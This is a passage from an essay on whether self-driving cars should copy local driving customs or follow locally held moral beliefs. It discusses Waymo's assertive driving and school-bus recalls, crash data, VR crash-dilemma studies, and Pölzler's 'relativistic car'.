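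Lu and colleagues also follow one car in each country. For the car in China, the mean error was 0.95 seconds for the refitted model and 3.43 seconds for a local model trained on 30% of the data. For the car in the US, the errors were 0.92 and 3.40 seconds. In the Chinese data, the refitted model also changed lanes about as often as the real drivers, in 32% of trajectories, while a local model trained on 5% of the data did so in 53%.

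The comparison between the refitted and unrefitted German models is more convincing, since only the weight differs. The comparison with the local models changes both the type of model and the source of the data. Lu and colleagues did not report training their own type of model from scratch on 1.33% of the Chinese data, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the German archetype and how much from a better design.

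### Culture or congestion?

The method has only been tried on motorways, in three countries. Motorways have no pedestrians, cyclists or roundabouts, which are probably where local customs matter most. The method also needs some local data, so it can't help in a place that has none. Lu and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and leave traffic regulations, signs and road layout out of the study.

A bigger problem is that the speeds Lu and colleagues report may reflect congestion rather than how people choose to drive. Most of the German traffic was moving at 54 to 162 km/h, while the Chinese and American traffic was mostly below 90. The study sorts drivers into conservative, moderate and aggressive thirds by speed and acceleration. The "conservative" Chinese drivers averaged about 8 km/h, and the conservative Americans about 11. The Chinese drivers were almost certainly in a traffic jam, since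 nobody chooses to drive that slowly on a motorway, and the paper that introduced the Chinese dataset describes it as covering "typical congestion scenarios".

The refitted weight may reflect the difference between free-flowing and congested traffic as much as any difference between German and Chinese drivers, since a German stuck in a jam would also drive at 8 km/h. Separating the two effects would require comparing drivers from the three countries in equally dense traffic. If the weight mostly reflects congestion, a car that used it on an empty Chinese motorway at night could drive unlike any local driver.

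Even a perfectly accurate weight would only describe what drivers do. The "reward" here is a score that is highest for the recorded behaviour, and it does not imply approval. If local drivers tailgate, a model that keeps a safe distance has a larger error than one that tailgates, so training pushes it towards tailgating. The weight is the same whether the drivers are proud of tailgating or ashamed of it. Driving data therefore cannot show whether a common practice has any moral authority.

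### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Waymo's robotaxis used to be known for being too polite. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, described how they became less polite in San Francisco. One driver said that in September 2025 she saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. A pedestrian complained that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front.

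Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt the traffic around them.

His example is a delivery lorry that has stopped in the lane ahead. A driver isn't supposed to cross the double yellow line, which in the US separates traffic going in opposite directions, but isn't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human would go round the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This seems like the right decision, and it shows how a local habit can resolve a conflict that the written rules leave open.

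The evidence of outright lawbreaking in Bindley's report varies in quality. Two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make a U-turn past a sign forbidding it. They pulled it over and spoke to a Waymo employee through the car's speaker, but California law at the time didn't let them cite a car without a driver. The evidence for the rolling stop is much weaker. A San Francisco resident, who admitted that she does rolling stops herself when it's safe, had heard from a friend that a Waymo slowed down at a junction without quite stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

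Waymo has adopted the detour round the lorry, rejected the rolling stop, and designed its software to keep to the posted speed limit. Under the practice standard alone, its cars would do rolling stops wherever most local drivers do them, so Waymo is using some other standard to decide which local habits the cars may copy. Ludwick's remarks suggest that it is a mixture of traffic flow, respect for the rules and what he calls common sense, none of which comes from counting what drivers do. Bindley's report does not establish whether Waymo changed the driving style by training on human driving or by adjusting parameters, so the case shows why a company might want a car to behave like the locals, but not how to make it do so.

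### Stopped school buses

The most serious complaints have involved school buses. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools nine. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while the buses were running. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* cites a district spokesperson who said the company refused.

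NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

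The filing doesn't mention the assertive style, and the two changes may be connected only by their timing. But the fault shows a danger in the reason Ludwick gave for the new style. Keeping out of other people's way is usually good manners, but here it overrode a rule that protects children. Waymo fixed this by giving the rule priority.

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. In his reply to the complaints, Waymo's chief safety officer cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. He also said he was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than people are.

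An incident on 12 January 2026, after the recall, shows how bad local practice can be. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, relies on video of a bus picking up children in Austin. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another car passed, the assistant wrongly answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by one more car.

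Five human drivers passed that bus, while the Waymo stopped until a human told it, in effect, that it could go. A car that copied the drivers around it would have passed the bus without asking anyone. One morning doesn't show what drivers in Austin usually do, and neither does a total of 10,000 violations without the number of times drivers stopped. Most drivers there may well stop for most buses, in which case the practice standard would have led to the right behavior, but only because most people happened to obey the law.

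On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

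California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because several had driven into active construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the US. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that Waymo issued two more recalls that month, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for responding badly to police officers directing traffic. These failures seem to have little to do with assertiveness, but they suggest that a car can learn to drive in the local style well before it can recognize construction zones and closed lanes as well as local drivers do.

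### Waymo's crash figures and the average driver

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, whoever was at fault. The figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to the end of June 2026. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* converts the figures for crashes with injuries to 0.42 per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers.

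The comparison leaves out motorways and can't account for the time of day. Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for injuries never reported to the police, a correction that Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts at 32%. Without this correction, Waymo would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes, so the correction doesn't explain the result. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the human figure includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the gap may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

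The best independent check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, very close to Waymo's own result. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. But the miles were driven from 2021 to 2024, so the study covers Waymo's older, more polite driving style.

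The only safety figures for the assertive version come from Waymo itself. Bindley's report quoted the company's claim of 91% fewer serious crashes and a total of 100 million miles. Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 94% after 220 million miles, and it is now 95% after 271 million. More than half of those miles came after the total Bindley quoted, and the record has not got worse. These are running totals over a changing set of cities, so they could hide a modest effect in either direction.

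If the figures are roughly right, they are a strong argument against copying average human driving, because a car with the average human crash record would have injury crashes about five and a half times as often as a Waymo.

People who want cars to follow local custom don't want them to copy impaired or inattentive drivers. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, pointed out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Those lapses raise the average crash rate, but they aren't how people usually drive. A car that merged and overtook like a local but stayed alert would keep some of Waymo's safety advantage. A regulator could also set the standard at a careful and competent human driver instead of an average one, as some laws do. How much of the advantage would remain depends on how much of it comes from alertness and how much from caution, and crash totals don't separate the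 two.

In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road near her school from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. The company says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph, the whole difference comes from faster braking, an advantage a car can keep even if it closely follows local customs. The comparison doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed outside a school with children about. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, especially when children are arriving or leaving.

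## Whether common practice is a moral standard

A carmaker whose cars perfectly copy local driving still has to explain why cars ought to drive that way. Some social scientists have held that custom makes an act right. If they are correct, the carmaker can answer that people there usually drive this way, and the practice standard needs no further defence.

### Custom as the source of right

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner argued in *Folkways* (1906) that common practice sets the moral standard. He used "folkways" to mean the habits that people in a group form as they try to meet their needs. A folkway becomes one of the group's "mores" when people believe it is good for the group and press one another to follow it. Sumner wrote that "in the folkways, whatever is, is right," and denied that anyone has an independent notion of right to test these customs against.

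According to that slogan, if most drivers in a town roll through stop signs, it is right to do so in that town. But by Sumner's own distinction, if the drivers do it out of impatience and nobody thinks it good for the town, the rolling stop is only a folkway, and the town's mores may favour the driver who stops.

The anthropologist Ruth Benedict defended a similar view in "Anthropology and the Abnormal" (1934). She described the Melanesian island of Dobu, where people lived in constant fear that their neighbours would poison them and thought one cheerful, helpful man was crazy. She concluded that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits" and that calling something morally good has historically meant the same as calling it habitual.

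Those two claims are inconsistent. A socially approved habit has to be both common and approved of, and many habits are common without being approved of. Benedict's evidence also supports only descriptive relativism, the view that moral beliefs differ between cultures.

Gilbert Harman's version, in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), is more careful. He thinks a morality arises when the members of a group reach an implicit agreement, in which each intends to act in certain ways on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. He borrows an example from David Hume, in which two people rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without having to say anything. On this view, a claim that someone morally ought to do something is relative to an agreement that person shares.

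Harman argues that moral duties come from implicit agreement, and that this explains why most people think the duty not to harm others is much stronger than the duty to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and the strong would gain little from a demanding duty to help, so they would not have agreed to one.

American driving speeds look rather like the kind of agreement Harman describes. In focus groups run by Steinbach and colleagues, drivers who didn't know the posted limit judged whether someone else was speeding mainly by whether that driver kept pace with traffic and seemed able to handle the car. A driver doing 100 mph among cars doing 78 breaks that understanding, even if many people do the same late on a Friday night. So a carmaker following Harman's account would look for the speed that drivers hold one another to, which is a better standard than the average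 speed.

If bargaining power shapes the agreement, an understanding among motorists about speed will suit motorists. Pedestrians have little to bargain with and may not be party to it at all.

### Failing by one's own standards

The main objection to treating common practice as a moral standard is that a society can fall short of its own standards. The political philosopher Michael Walzer allows for this even though he has a lot of sympathy for local standards. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that a society is just when its members live in a way "faithful to the shared understandings of the members", but people can be unfaithful to an understanding they share. Walzer's example is American medical care. Americans spent public money on hospitals and research, which treats care as something the community owes to the sick, but then let income determine who got it. A critic could condemn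 that by appealing to what Americans already believed.

If a resident said, "We all drive too fast past the school," her neighbours would understand her, and many would agree. But if common practice determined what is right, she would be contradicting herself.

Harman has a partial answer. The intentions that make up an agreement can conflict, so a group may intend both to keep its children safe and to drive past the school at 40 mph. The resident can then use the first intention to argue against the second. But she is appealing to what her neighbours intend and care about, which moves Harman's account from the practice standard towards the shared-belief standard.

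Pölzler bases his relativistic car on a society's beliefs but does not argue for preferring them to its practices. The example of the resident provides the best argument for Pölzler's choice. People fall into habits through hurry or inattention, but they are prepared to defend their moral beliefs and can use them to criticise what they do. Choosing belief does not solve the related problem of the reformer who thinks the majority's beliefs are wrong.

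The best argument for treating common practice as a moral standard is that people can easily profess beliefs they don't act on. Anyone can say in a survey that speeding is wrong, but slowing down adds several minutes to a drive. How people drive when safety takes extra time may show how they really weigh time against risk. Practice also covers thousands of situations that no questionnaire describes. On this view, much of the gap between belief and practice exists because people profess standards they don't really hold.

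### What American drivers condemn and what they admit

Zhang and Steinbach give the most recent figures on that gap, from a survey in July and August 2025. The last column shows the smallest share of drivers who must have done what they themselves call dangerous, calculated as in the motorway example.

| Behaviour | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Did it in the past 30 days | Least possible overlap |
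|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a text or email on a hand-held phone | 91% | 38% | 29% |
| Sending a text or email | 93% | 28% | 21% |
| Driving while drowsy | 95% | 20% | 15% |
| Holding a phone to talk | 69% | 32% | 1% |
| Driving after drinking | 93% | 7% | 0% |

Calling something dangerous is weaker than calling it wrong. Supporting a legal ban comes closer to calling it wrong, and 83% of the drivers supported a law against talking on a handheld phone while driving. Since 32% had recently done this themselves, at least 15% had done something they wanted to ban.

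In an older edition of the survey, which asked about condemnation directly, 65% of drivers called speeding by 10 mph or more on residential streets completely unacceptable, while 44% admitted doing it (Claims Journal, 2015). Similarly, 73% called running red lights completely unacceptable, while 36% admitted doing it. In both cases, at least 9% of drivers must have done what they called completely unacceptable.

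This is good evidence that Walzer's kind of failure is common among individuals. It is weaker evidence that a car following common practice would behave differently from one following shared belief. The two standards conflict only when most people do something that most people condemn, and 44% and 36% are minorities. A car that does what most drivers do would stop at red lights, as most people think it should.

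Speeding on freeways is the obvious example of a common practice that people condemn, but it is also where condemnation is weakest. Streetsblog USA's *Why So Many U.S. Drivers Think Speeding Is Perfectly Safe* (2023) gives figures from another edition of the survey. Only 46.5% of drivers thought it very or extremely dangerous to exceed a freeway limit by more than 15 mph, and 40.6% had done so at least a few times in the past month. For driving 10 mph over the limit in a residential area, 60.5% thought it that dangerous and 27.7% had done it that often. Drivers speed less where they think it more dangerous, so common practice and moral belief may coincide in everyday driving more often than the philosophical argument suggests.

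The survey figures for behaviour could be too low or too high. People may not admit to breaking the law, and the researchers told Streetsblog USA that the truth was probably worse. Zhang and Steinbach also list deliberate misreporting among the possible biases in their survey. But a question about the past 30 days counts someone who sped once the same as someone who speeds every morning. That may be why far more drivers admitted to fast freeway driving in the 2025 survey than NHTSA's roadside measurements suggest. Measuring cars on the road is a better way to find out how people usually drive.

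Asking drivers about one another isn't much help in finding out how people usually drive. In the 2025 survey, 91% said that people in their neighbourhood drive too fast on freeways, but a few fast neighbours would be enough to produce that answer. And 78% thought they drove more safely than other people, while 1% thought they drove less safely.

Some of the condemnation is surely for show. But Steinbach and colleagues found that drivers who speed make excuses for it, such as playing down the consequences, blaming the traffic, or distinguishing safe speeding from the dangerous kind. People don't usually make excuses for something they see nothing wrong with. The same survey found a different attitude among 23% of drivers, which the researchers sum up as "Everyone speeds, and it's usually not a big deal." Those drivers reason much as Sumner did, but most American drivers have a standard that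 isn't simply what other drivers do.

### Choices in simulated crashes

Crash dilemmas are too rare for people to have developed a common practice for handling them, but researchers can approximate one by having people drive a virtual-reality car and recording whom they hit.

For *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues recruited 216 unpaid volunteers in Osnabrück, Germany, at the university and in places such as the city hall waiting room. They analysed data from 189, whose average age was 24. Each participant sat in a virtual car moving through fog at 36 km/h and had four seconds to choose between two lanes with the arrow keys.

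Only 7 of the 189 participants hit the larger group when one lane held one adult and the other held two or six, and 12 did when the other held four. Participants usually spared the younger person, and most would drive onto a pavement and hit one pedestrian to save several people in the road. In the last set of trials, one lane ended at a cliff and the other contained two to seven people. The choices best fitted a model in which participants consistently drove off the cliff when there were at least five people to save.

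That willingness to die is hard to reconcile with Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them. The obvious explanation is that nobody dies in a simulator. Some participants also thought the car was going too slowly to kill anyone, and one drove into the group for that reason, expecting to injure people at worst. Others dropped out because they didn't want to hit anyone, even virtually. A "practice" inferred from the remaining data leaves out the people who objected most strongly to making the choice.

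In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) ran two studies to test whether people choose differently when they only read about a crash. In the first, 43 people chose in VR and 42 at an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone did 20 trials with realistic scenes and 20 with text. In the second, 93 people used VR and had either about four seconds or less than two to decide.

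The method made little difference. Across conditions, participants saved children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The shortest time limits weakened the preference for the young, perhaps because people pressed the wrong key or misjudged someone's age. Most participants were students, so the percentages are weak evidence of what Germans in general would do, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

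Studies of other dilemmas have found a large gap between what people say they would do and what they do. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment on the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man into its path. Among participants who read a description, 20% judged pushing him acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 70% of those who faced the choice in VR pushed him. The groups were small and made up of different people, but a larger follow-up found a similar gap, 63% against 10%.

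### Whether a snap decision shows what someone believes

The dispute over these experiments began with an earlier study from the same Osnabrück group. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) argued that moral judgement depends heavily on context, so models of ethics for self-driving cars should aim to match the decisions humans make in the same context. The researchers recorded people's choices in simulated crashes and fitted a model that gives each possible victim a numerical value.

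The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) objected in a published commentary that the data show only what people do. They don't establish what cars ought to do unless human snap decisions determine what is right, and Keeling sees no reason to accept that premise. A car's designers have months to think carefully, which people can't do in the last seconds before a crash. He would rather start from a developed moral theory, such as utilitarianism or contractualism.

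Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, replied that participants with four seconds to decide were strikingly consistent, which doesn't suggest that their thinking broke down. They also pointed out that philosophers haven't agreed on the best theory, and that a car following utilitarianism might steer towards a cyclist wearing a helmet because she is better protected. They denied wanting cars to copy people unreflectively, and said engineers could take initial values from the experiments and then remove any factor, such as age, that the law or a moral theory rules out.

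The reply succeeds against the suggestion that engineers can simply pick the best existing theory. But anyone who gives it accepts Keeling's main point. If a higher rule can remove the preference for children from the model, the rule has authority and the observed choices are only evidence. Consistency doesn't give the choices authority either, since people can be consistently prejudiced.

A driving experiment in Pucci and Gagliardi's review shows that what drivers do can differ from what they believe is right. Drivers had two seconds to choose a lane in poor visibility. When one lane held five pedestrians and the other held one, only 43% hit the one. When the other lane was empty, only 62.5% avoided the five. Presumably none of the remaining drivers believed it was right to run over five people with an empty lane beside them. A car that copied these drivers would repeat their mistake.

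The footbridge results are harder to dismiss, because a vivid scene may make people notice something that a description leaves out. In another reviewed experiment, participants in VR tended to explain their choice by the consequences for the people on the track and the bridge, while those who only read about the scenario talked more about the consequences for themselves. The VR participants' explanations sound more like moral thinking than panic. A researcher could check by asking them, after they took off the headset, whether they stood by what they had done. If they did, their choice matches their belief. If they said they had been wrong, that later judgment is the one that should count under the shared-belief standard.

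When researchers told participants that most other people had programmed their cars to protect pedestrians, more participants did the same. So common practice partly reflects what people think the practice is, which makes it a poor foundation for a moral standard.

### When a custom creates a duty

A car should still take custom into account. The strongest argument for doing so doesn't depend on Sumner's view, and a universalist can accept it.

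The argument starts from what David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. A convention is a regularity in behavior that solves such a problem. People conform to it because they expect others to, and they prefer to conform as long as others do. Drivers approaching one another at speed can't stop to negotiate, so each relies on what people there usually do. Someone who departs from the custom without warning endangers people who reasonably relied on it. Everyone has a duty not to endanger others needlessly, so everyone has a duty to follow the custom in such cases.

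The argument for conforming to what others expect rests on the duty not to endanger people, so it gives no reason to conform when nobody's safety depends on that expectation.

Suppose an AV joins a motorway where the traffic is moving at 78 mph, and the nearest car behind it is one second, or about 35 metres, away. If the AV merges at 50 mph, the driver behind has less than three seconds to react before the cars collide. If it merges at 70 mph, she has almost ten. The risk of being hit from behind is therefore a strong reason not to join far below the speed of the traffic, but a weak reason to exceed a 70 mph limit. At 78 mph the AV would also carry about 24% more energy into any crash than at 70 mph.

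Going along with speeding may also encourage other drivers to speed. In AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding*, David Yang, who heads the AAA Foundation, warned about the culture that develops when people take their cues from surrounding traffic instead of the posted limit. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who thought risky driving was more common in their neighbourhood were more likely to do it themselves. It is uncertain which causes which, because people who speed may assume that everyone does. But a large fleet of speeding AVs would be part of the traffic other drivers take their cues from.

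Customs about yielding fit the argument better. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, although the law gives the oncoming traffic priority. If an AV is the first oncoming car, it should wait a moment, because the driver opposite may well turn in front of it. Waiting delays the AV by about a second. If the AV is the car turning left, letting the oncoming traffic go first may annoy the driver behind, but it puts hardly anyone at risk. Turning early relies on the oncoming driver knowing the custom, and a driver from out of state may not. The argument therefore supports making room for a customary move much more strongly than it supports making the move.

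The same is true of rolling stops. An AV should expect other drivers to roll through a stop sign, and it should brake early and smoothly so that a driver behind who expects it to roll has time to stop. The AV itself has little reason to roll through, and a pedestrian at the junction may be relying on it to stop. A blind pedestrian may be listening for the car to stop.

People's expectations can also change. Drivers can often recognise a robotaxi, and those who meet one every day will learn that it always stops completely. The convention argument is therefore strongest when AVs are new to a city and gets weaker as people get used to them.

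### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 18 experts on AVs about conflicts like these for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). Twelve of the experts were from universities and six from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The researchers asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and the answers fell into 13 kinds of reason, including adapting to local culture and norms.

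Most of what the study reports about local custom comes from two experts. A Dutch social scientist said that customs such as who yields to whom vary between regions, and that AVs should recognise and adapt to them. An American safety consultant said that AVs should follow the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, as some do at roundabouts. The two positions are compatible and together make a sensible rule, but the study doesn't show that all 18 experts agree with it.

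The consultant also thought, however, that a car should match the speed of the traffic, even above the posted limit, when keeping to the limit would increase risk. In both cases, whether the car should follow the custom depends on safety, which is close to what the convention argument implies.

The researchers then showed the experts a video in which an AV taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast as the car. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it, and there is no safe passing zone in sight. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next, and some volunteered what ought to happen.

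Several interviewees said that the car should cross the line and overtake, because crawling behind a cyclist makes the cyclist uneasy, frustrates the drivers behind and may tempt them into something dangerous. Only one, the sole specialist in the legal aspects of AVs, said outright that the car should stay behind. The interviewers didn't ask everyone for a moral verdict, so these answers don't show how opinion divided among the 18 interviewees. Nor can the interviewees represent the public, since they were chosen partly through the researchers' own contacts and there were so few of them.

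Their reasons are more useful than their number. Hardly any depended on the fact that most drivers would overtake. They concerned the cyclist's comfort, the traffic behind and the risk of the manoeuvre, which would matter just as much in a town where everybody waited. Because a lane that is empty now may not be empty in five seconds, the car would also have to see far enough ahead. If it couldn't, overtaking would be unsafe whatever the local custom.

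One of the ethicists distinguished between two traffic violations that the law and common practice treat alike. This expert wanted an AV to stop at a red light even when there was no danger, out of respect for shared norms, but thought human drivers would find it "stupid" for the car to stay behind the cyclist when the opposite lane was empty. Running the light and crossing the double yellow line would both break a traffic rule without endangering anyone. The difference seems to be that people regard red lights as binding and double yellow lines as open to exceptions. That is a fact about what people believe, and counting how often they cross each one would be an indirect way to discover it.

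## Programming a car by what a society believes is right

Asking residents what they believe is a more direct way to learn their morality than watching them drive. Thomas Pölzler, a philosopher at the University of Graz, describes a "relativistic car" that would be programmed with the answers. Engineers would program it as if the moral beliefs of the society it is driving in determined what is right and wrong. Pölzler doesn't endorse the car, but he wants philosophers to consider it because almost everyone writing about AV crashes had assumed that a single morality applies everywhere.

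### How the car gets its rules

Pölzler uses a deliberately simple version of relativism, in which an action is right if and only if most members of a society believe it is. The beliefs that count are those of the society where the car is driving, so a car built in Germany and sold in Japan would follow Japanese beliefs, whatever its owner thinks and however people there drive. He compares this to the proverb "When in Rome, do as the Romans do", except that the car does what the Romans believe is right.

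Somebody would first have to find out what residents think a car should do in cases such as that of the boy and the adult. If most residents say it should spare the boy, any car in their country would spare him. For the many cases nobody has asked about, engineers would have to infer answers from residents' general values, such as how much they care about fairness or authority. The car would still obey local law, so these beliefs would decide only what the law leaves open.

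Programming a car by relativism also requires a different kind of justification. A utilitarian defends a crash rule by adding up harms, and a contractualist by asking what everyone could reasonably agree to. A relativist can say only that most people in the society believe in the rule, even to a mother who asks why the car killed her son.

Philosophers have been slow to take up the idea. In May 2024, the PhilPapers index, which is far from complete, listed no works citing Pölzler's paper, and no direct reply seems to have appeared since. The nearest later work is a 2025 book by Paulo and Kirchmair, reviewed by Hölzer and subtitled *How to Regulate Them and Why Your Opinion Matters*. But a regulator can take people's opinions into account without thinking that those opinions make anything right. Most objections to the relativistic car therefore come from the much older debate about relativism.

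### From Russia into China

Pölzler gives the example of a car crossing a border. In the Moral Machine study, people in a group of mostly eastern countries, including China, gave less weight to sparing the young than people elsewhere did. Russia belongs to a western group. If these answers reflect what people in the two countries believe, a relativistic car driving from Russia into China should give less weight to sparing the boy once it crosses the border.

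Changing the weight given to a factor does not always change whom the car hits. Suppose the car gives the boy points for his youth and the adult points for having the right of way, then spares whoever has more points. The points in this table are invented.

| Where the car is | Points for youth | Points for right of way | Whom it spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5 | 3 | The boy |
| China, if beliefs differ slightly | 4 | 3 | The boy |
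| China, if beliefs differ a lot | 2 | 3 | The adult |

To program the car, engineers therefore need to know how much less Chinese respondents care about youth and how much weight residents give to the right of way, since that weight may also change at the border. The averages for two large groups of countries don't even show that Russia and China themselves differ.

A car could easily switch weights based on its location, but it is harder to say whose beliefs should count near a border. Pölzler chooses the local society because its members' lives depend on the program. That reason applies just as much to a Russian family on holiday in China, and nobody has asked them what they believe. The reason works well enough where nearly everyone on the street is a resident, but less well in a border town full of visitors.

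### Can a whole culture be wrong?

Pölzler offers two arguments for taking relativism seriously, without claiming that either proves it. One is based on moral disagreement between cultures, both about how cars should treat the young and about larger matters such as loyalty, authority and purity. If there were one true morality, at least one culture would be mistaken in each of these disagreements. Pölzler finds it implausible that so many people could be so wrong about morality. Relativists conclude that each culture probably has its own moral truth.

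Universalists can reply that whole cultures have been wrong before. Many societies accepted slavery, and most people now think those societies were mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, universalists often blame such errors on prejudice, ideology or self-interest. Slave owners, for example, had an interest in believing that slavery was acceptable. This explanation is less convincing for the boy and the adult, because Russia and China both have plenty of young and old people, and it's hard to see whose interests would produce the difference.

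The claim that so many people can't be wrong also causes trouble for relativists. Suppose 55% of people in China believe the car should spare the adult. On Pölzler's definition, the other 45% are mistaken, and they far outnumber the population of Russia. Someone who can't believe that all Russians are wrong about the boy should find it at least as hard to believe that several hundred million Chinese people are.

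Some apparent moral disagreements are really about facts. Pölzler gives the example of abortion, where people who agree about the value of life may disagree about whether a fetus feels pain. People who disagree about the boy may likewise disagree about whether a child his age understands a traffic signal, or whether sparing those who ignore signals would encourage more people to ignore them. If these factual disagreements explained the whole difference, Russians and Chinese people would share a morality, and better information should make their answers more alike. Relativists need cases in which people agree about all the relevant facts and still disagree, and a survey that records only whom people would spare isn't enough to identify such cases.

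Societies also disagree less than the argument suggests. *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values* (Lester, 2019), a New Yorker article about the Moral Machine, reports that the researchers found three strong preferences they thought could be a starting point for common rules: sparing humans over animals, sparing more lives, and sparing the young. The dispute about age is therefore mostly about how much it should count. A universalist should expect some such disagreement, since people can share a value and still find it hard to weigh against another.

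Nihilists, who think there are no moral truths, can accept everything relativists say about disagreement. If nothing is right or wrong, we should expect cultures to disagree. Pölzler acknowledges that relativists have to show that their view explains disagreement better than nihilism does. The difference matters less to a carmaker than it might seem, because a nihilist carmaker still has to put some rule in the car. She may well choose the one that residents like, since she thinks no moral truth counts against it.

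Relativism may also imply that societies with different moral beliefs don't actually disagree, even though the argument began with the observation that they do. If "the car should spare the boy" is true relative to Russia and false relative to China, a Russian who asserts it and a Chinese person who denies it can both be right. They then seem to disagree no more than two people in different cities who report different weather. A relativist can answer that they still want incompatible things if both countries have to adopt a single setting, but that conflict disappears if each country has its own.

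### What ordinary people think about moral truth

Pölzler also argues that a theory of moral judgement should fit how ordinary people understand their own moral judgements. Otherwise philosophers risk analysing a concept that nobody else uses. Philosophers used to assume that most people are universalists, but recent experiments suggest otherwise.

A common method is to describe two people who disagree about a moral question, then ask participants whether both could be right. In a study by Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, many more participants thought both could be right than thought only one or neither could be. Sarkissian and colleagues found that participants became less universalist as the researchers drew attention to the cultural distance between the two people. That result fits the relativistic car quite well, because it suggests that people expect one answer within a culture and accept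 different answers across cultures.

The wider evidence on whether people think moral questions have a single right answer is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more inclined to think so about robbery than about abortion, and more inclined to think so when they believe that most people agree. They also give more universalist answers when they are competing than when they are cooperating, and when they want to punish someone, though these conditions seem to have little to do with moral truth. Many of the studies measure only whether people reject universalism, which nihilists do as well as relativists. Some philosophers still take the evidence to show that many or most people are relativists.

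If people treat crash dilemmas as they treat other moral questions, they may well be relativists about the choice between the boy and the adult, which divides opinion, and universalists about a car that aims at people of one race. Ordinary opinion would then support neither fully relativist nor fully universalist programming.

Even if everyone were a relativist, that would show only what people mean when they call something right, not that anything is right in that sense. People once agreed on what "witch" meant, but there were no witches. Pölzler claims only that ordinary opinion gives relativism some support, which seems fair.

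### Four practical advantages

Pölzler thinks a relativistic car would have practical advantages even for people who are unsure whether relativism is true.

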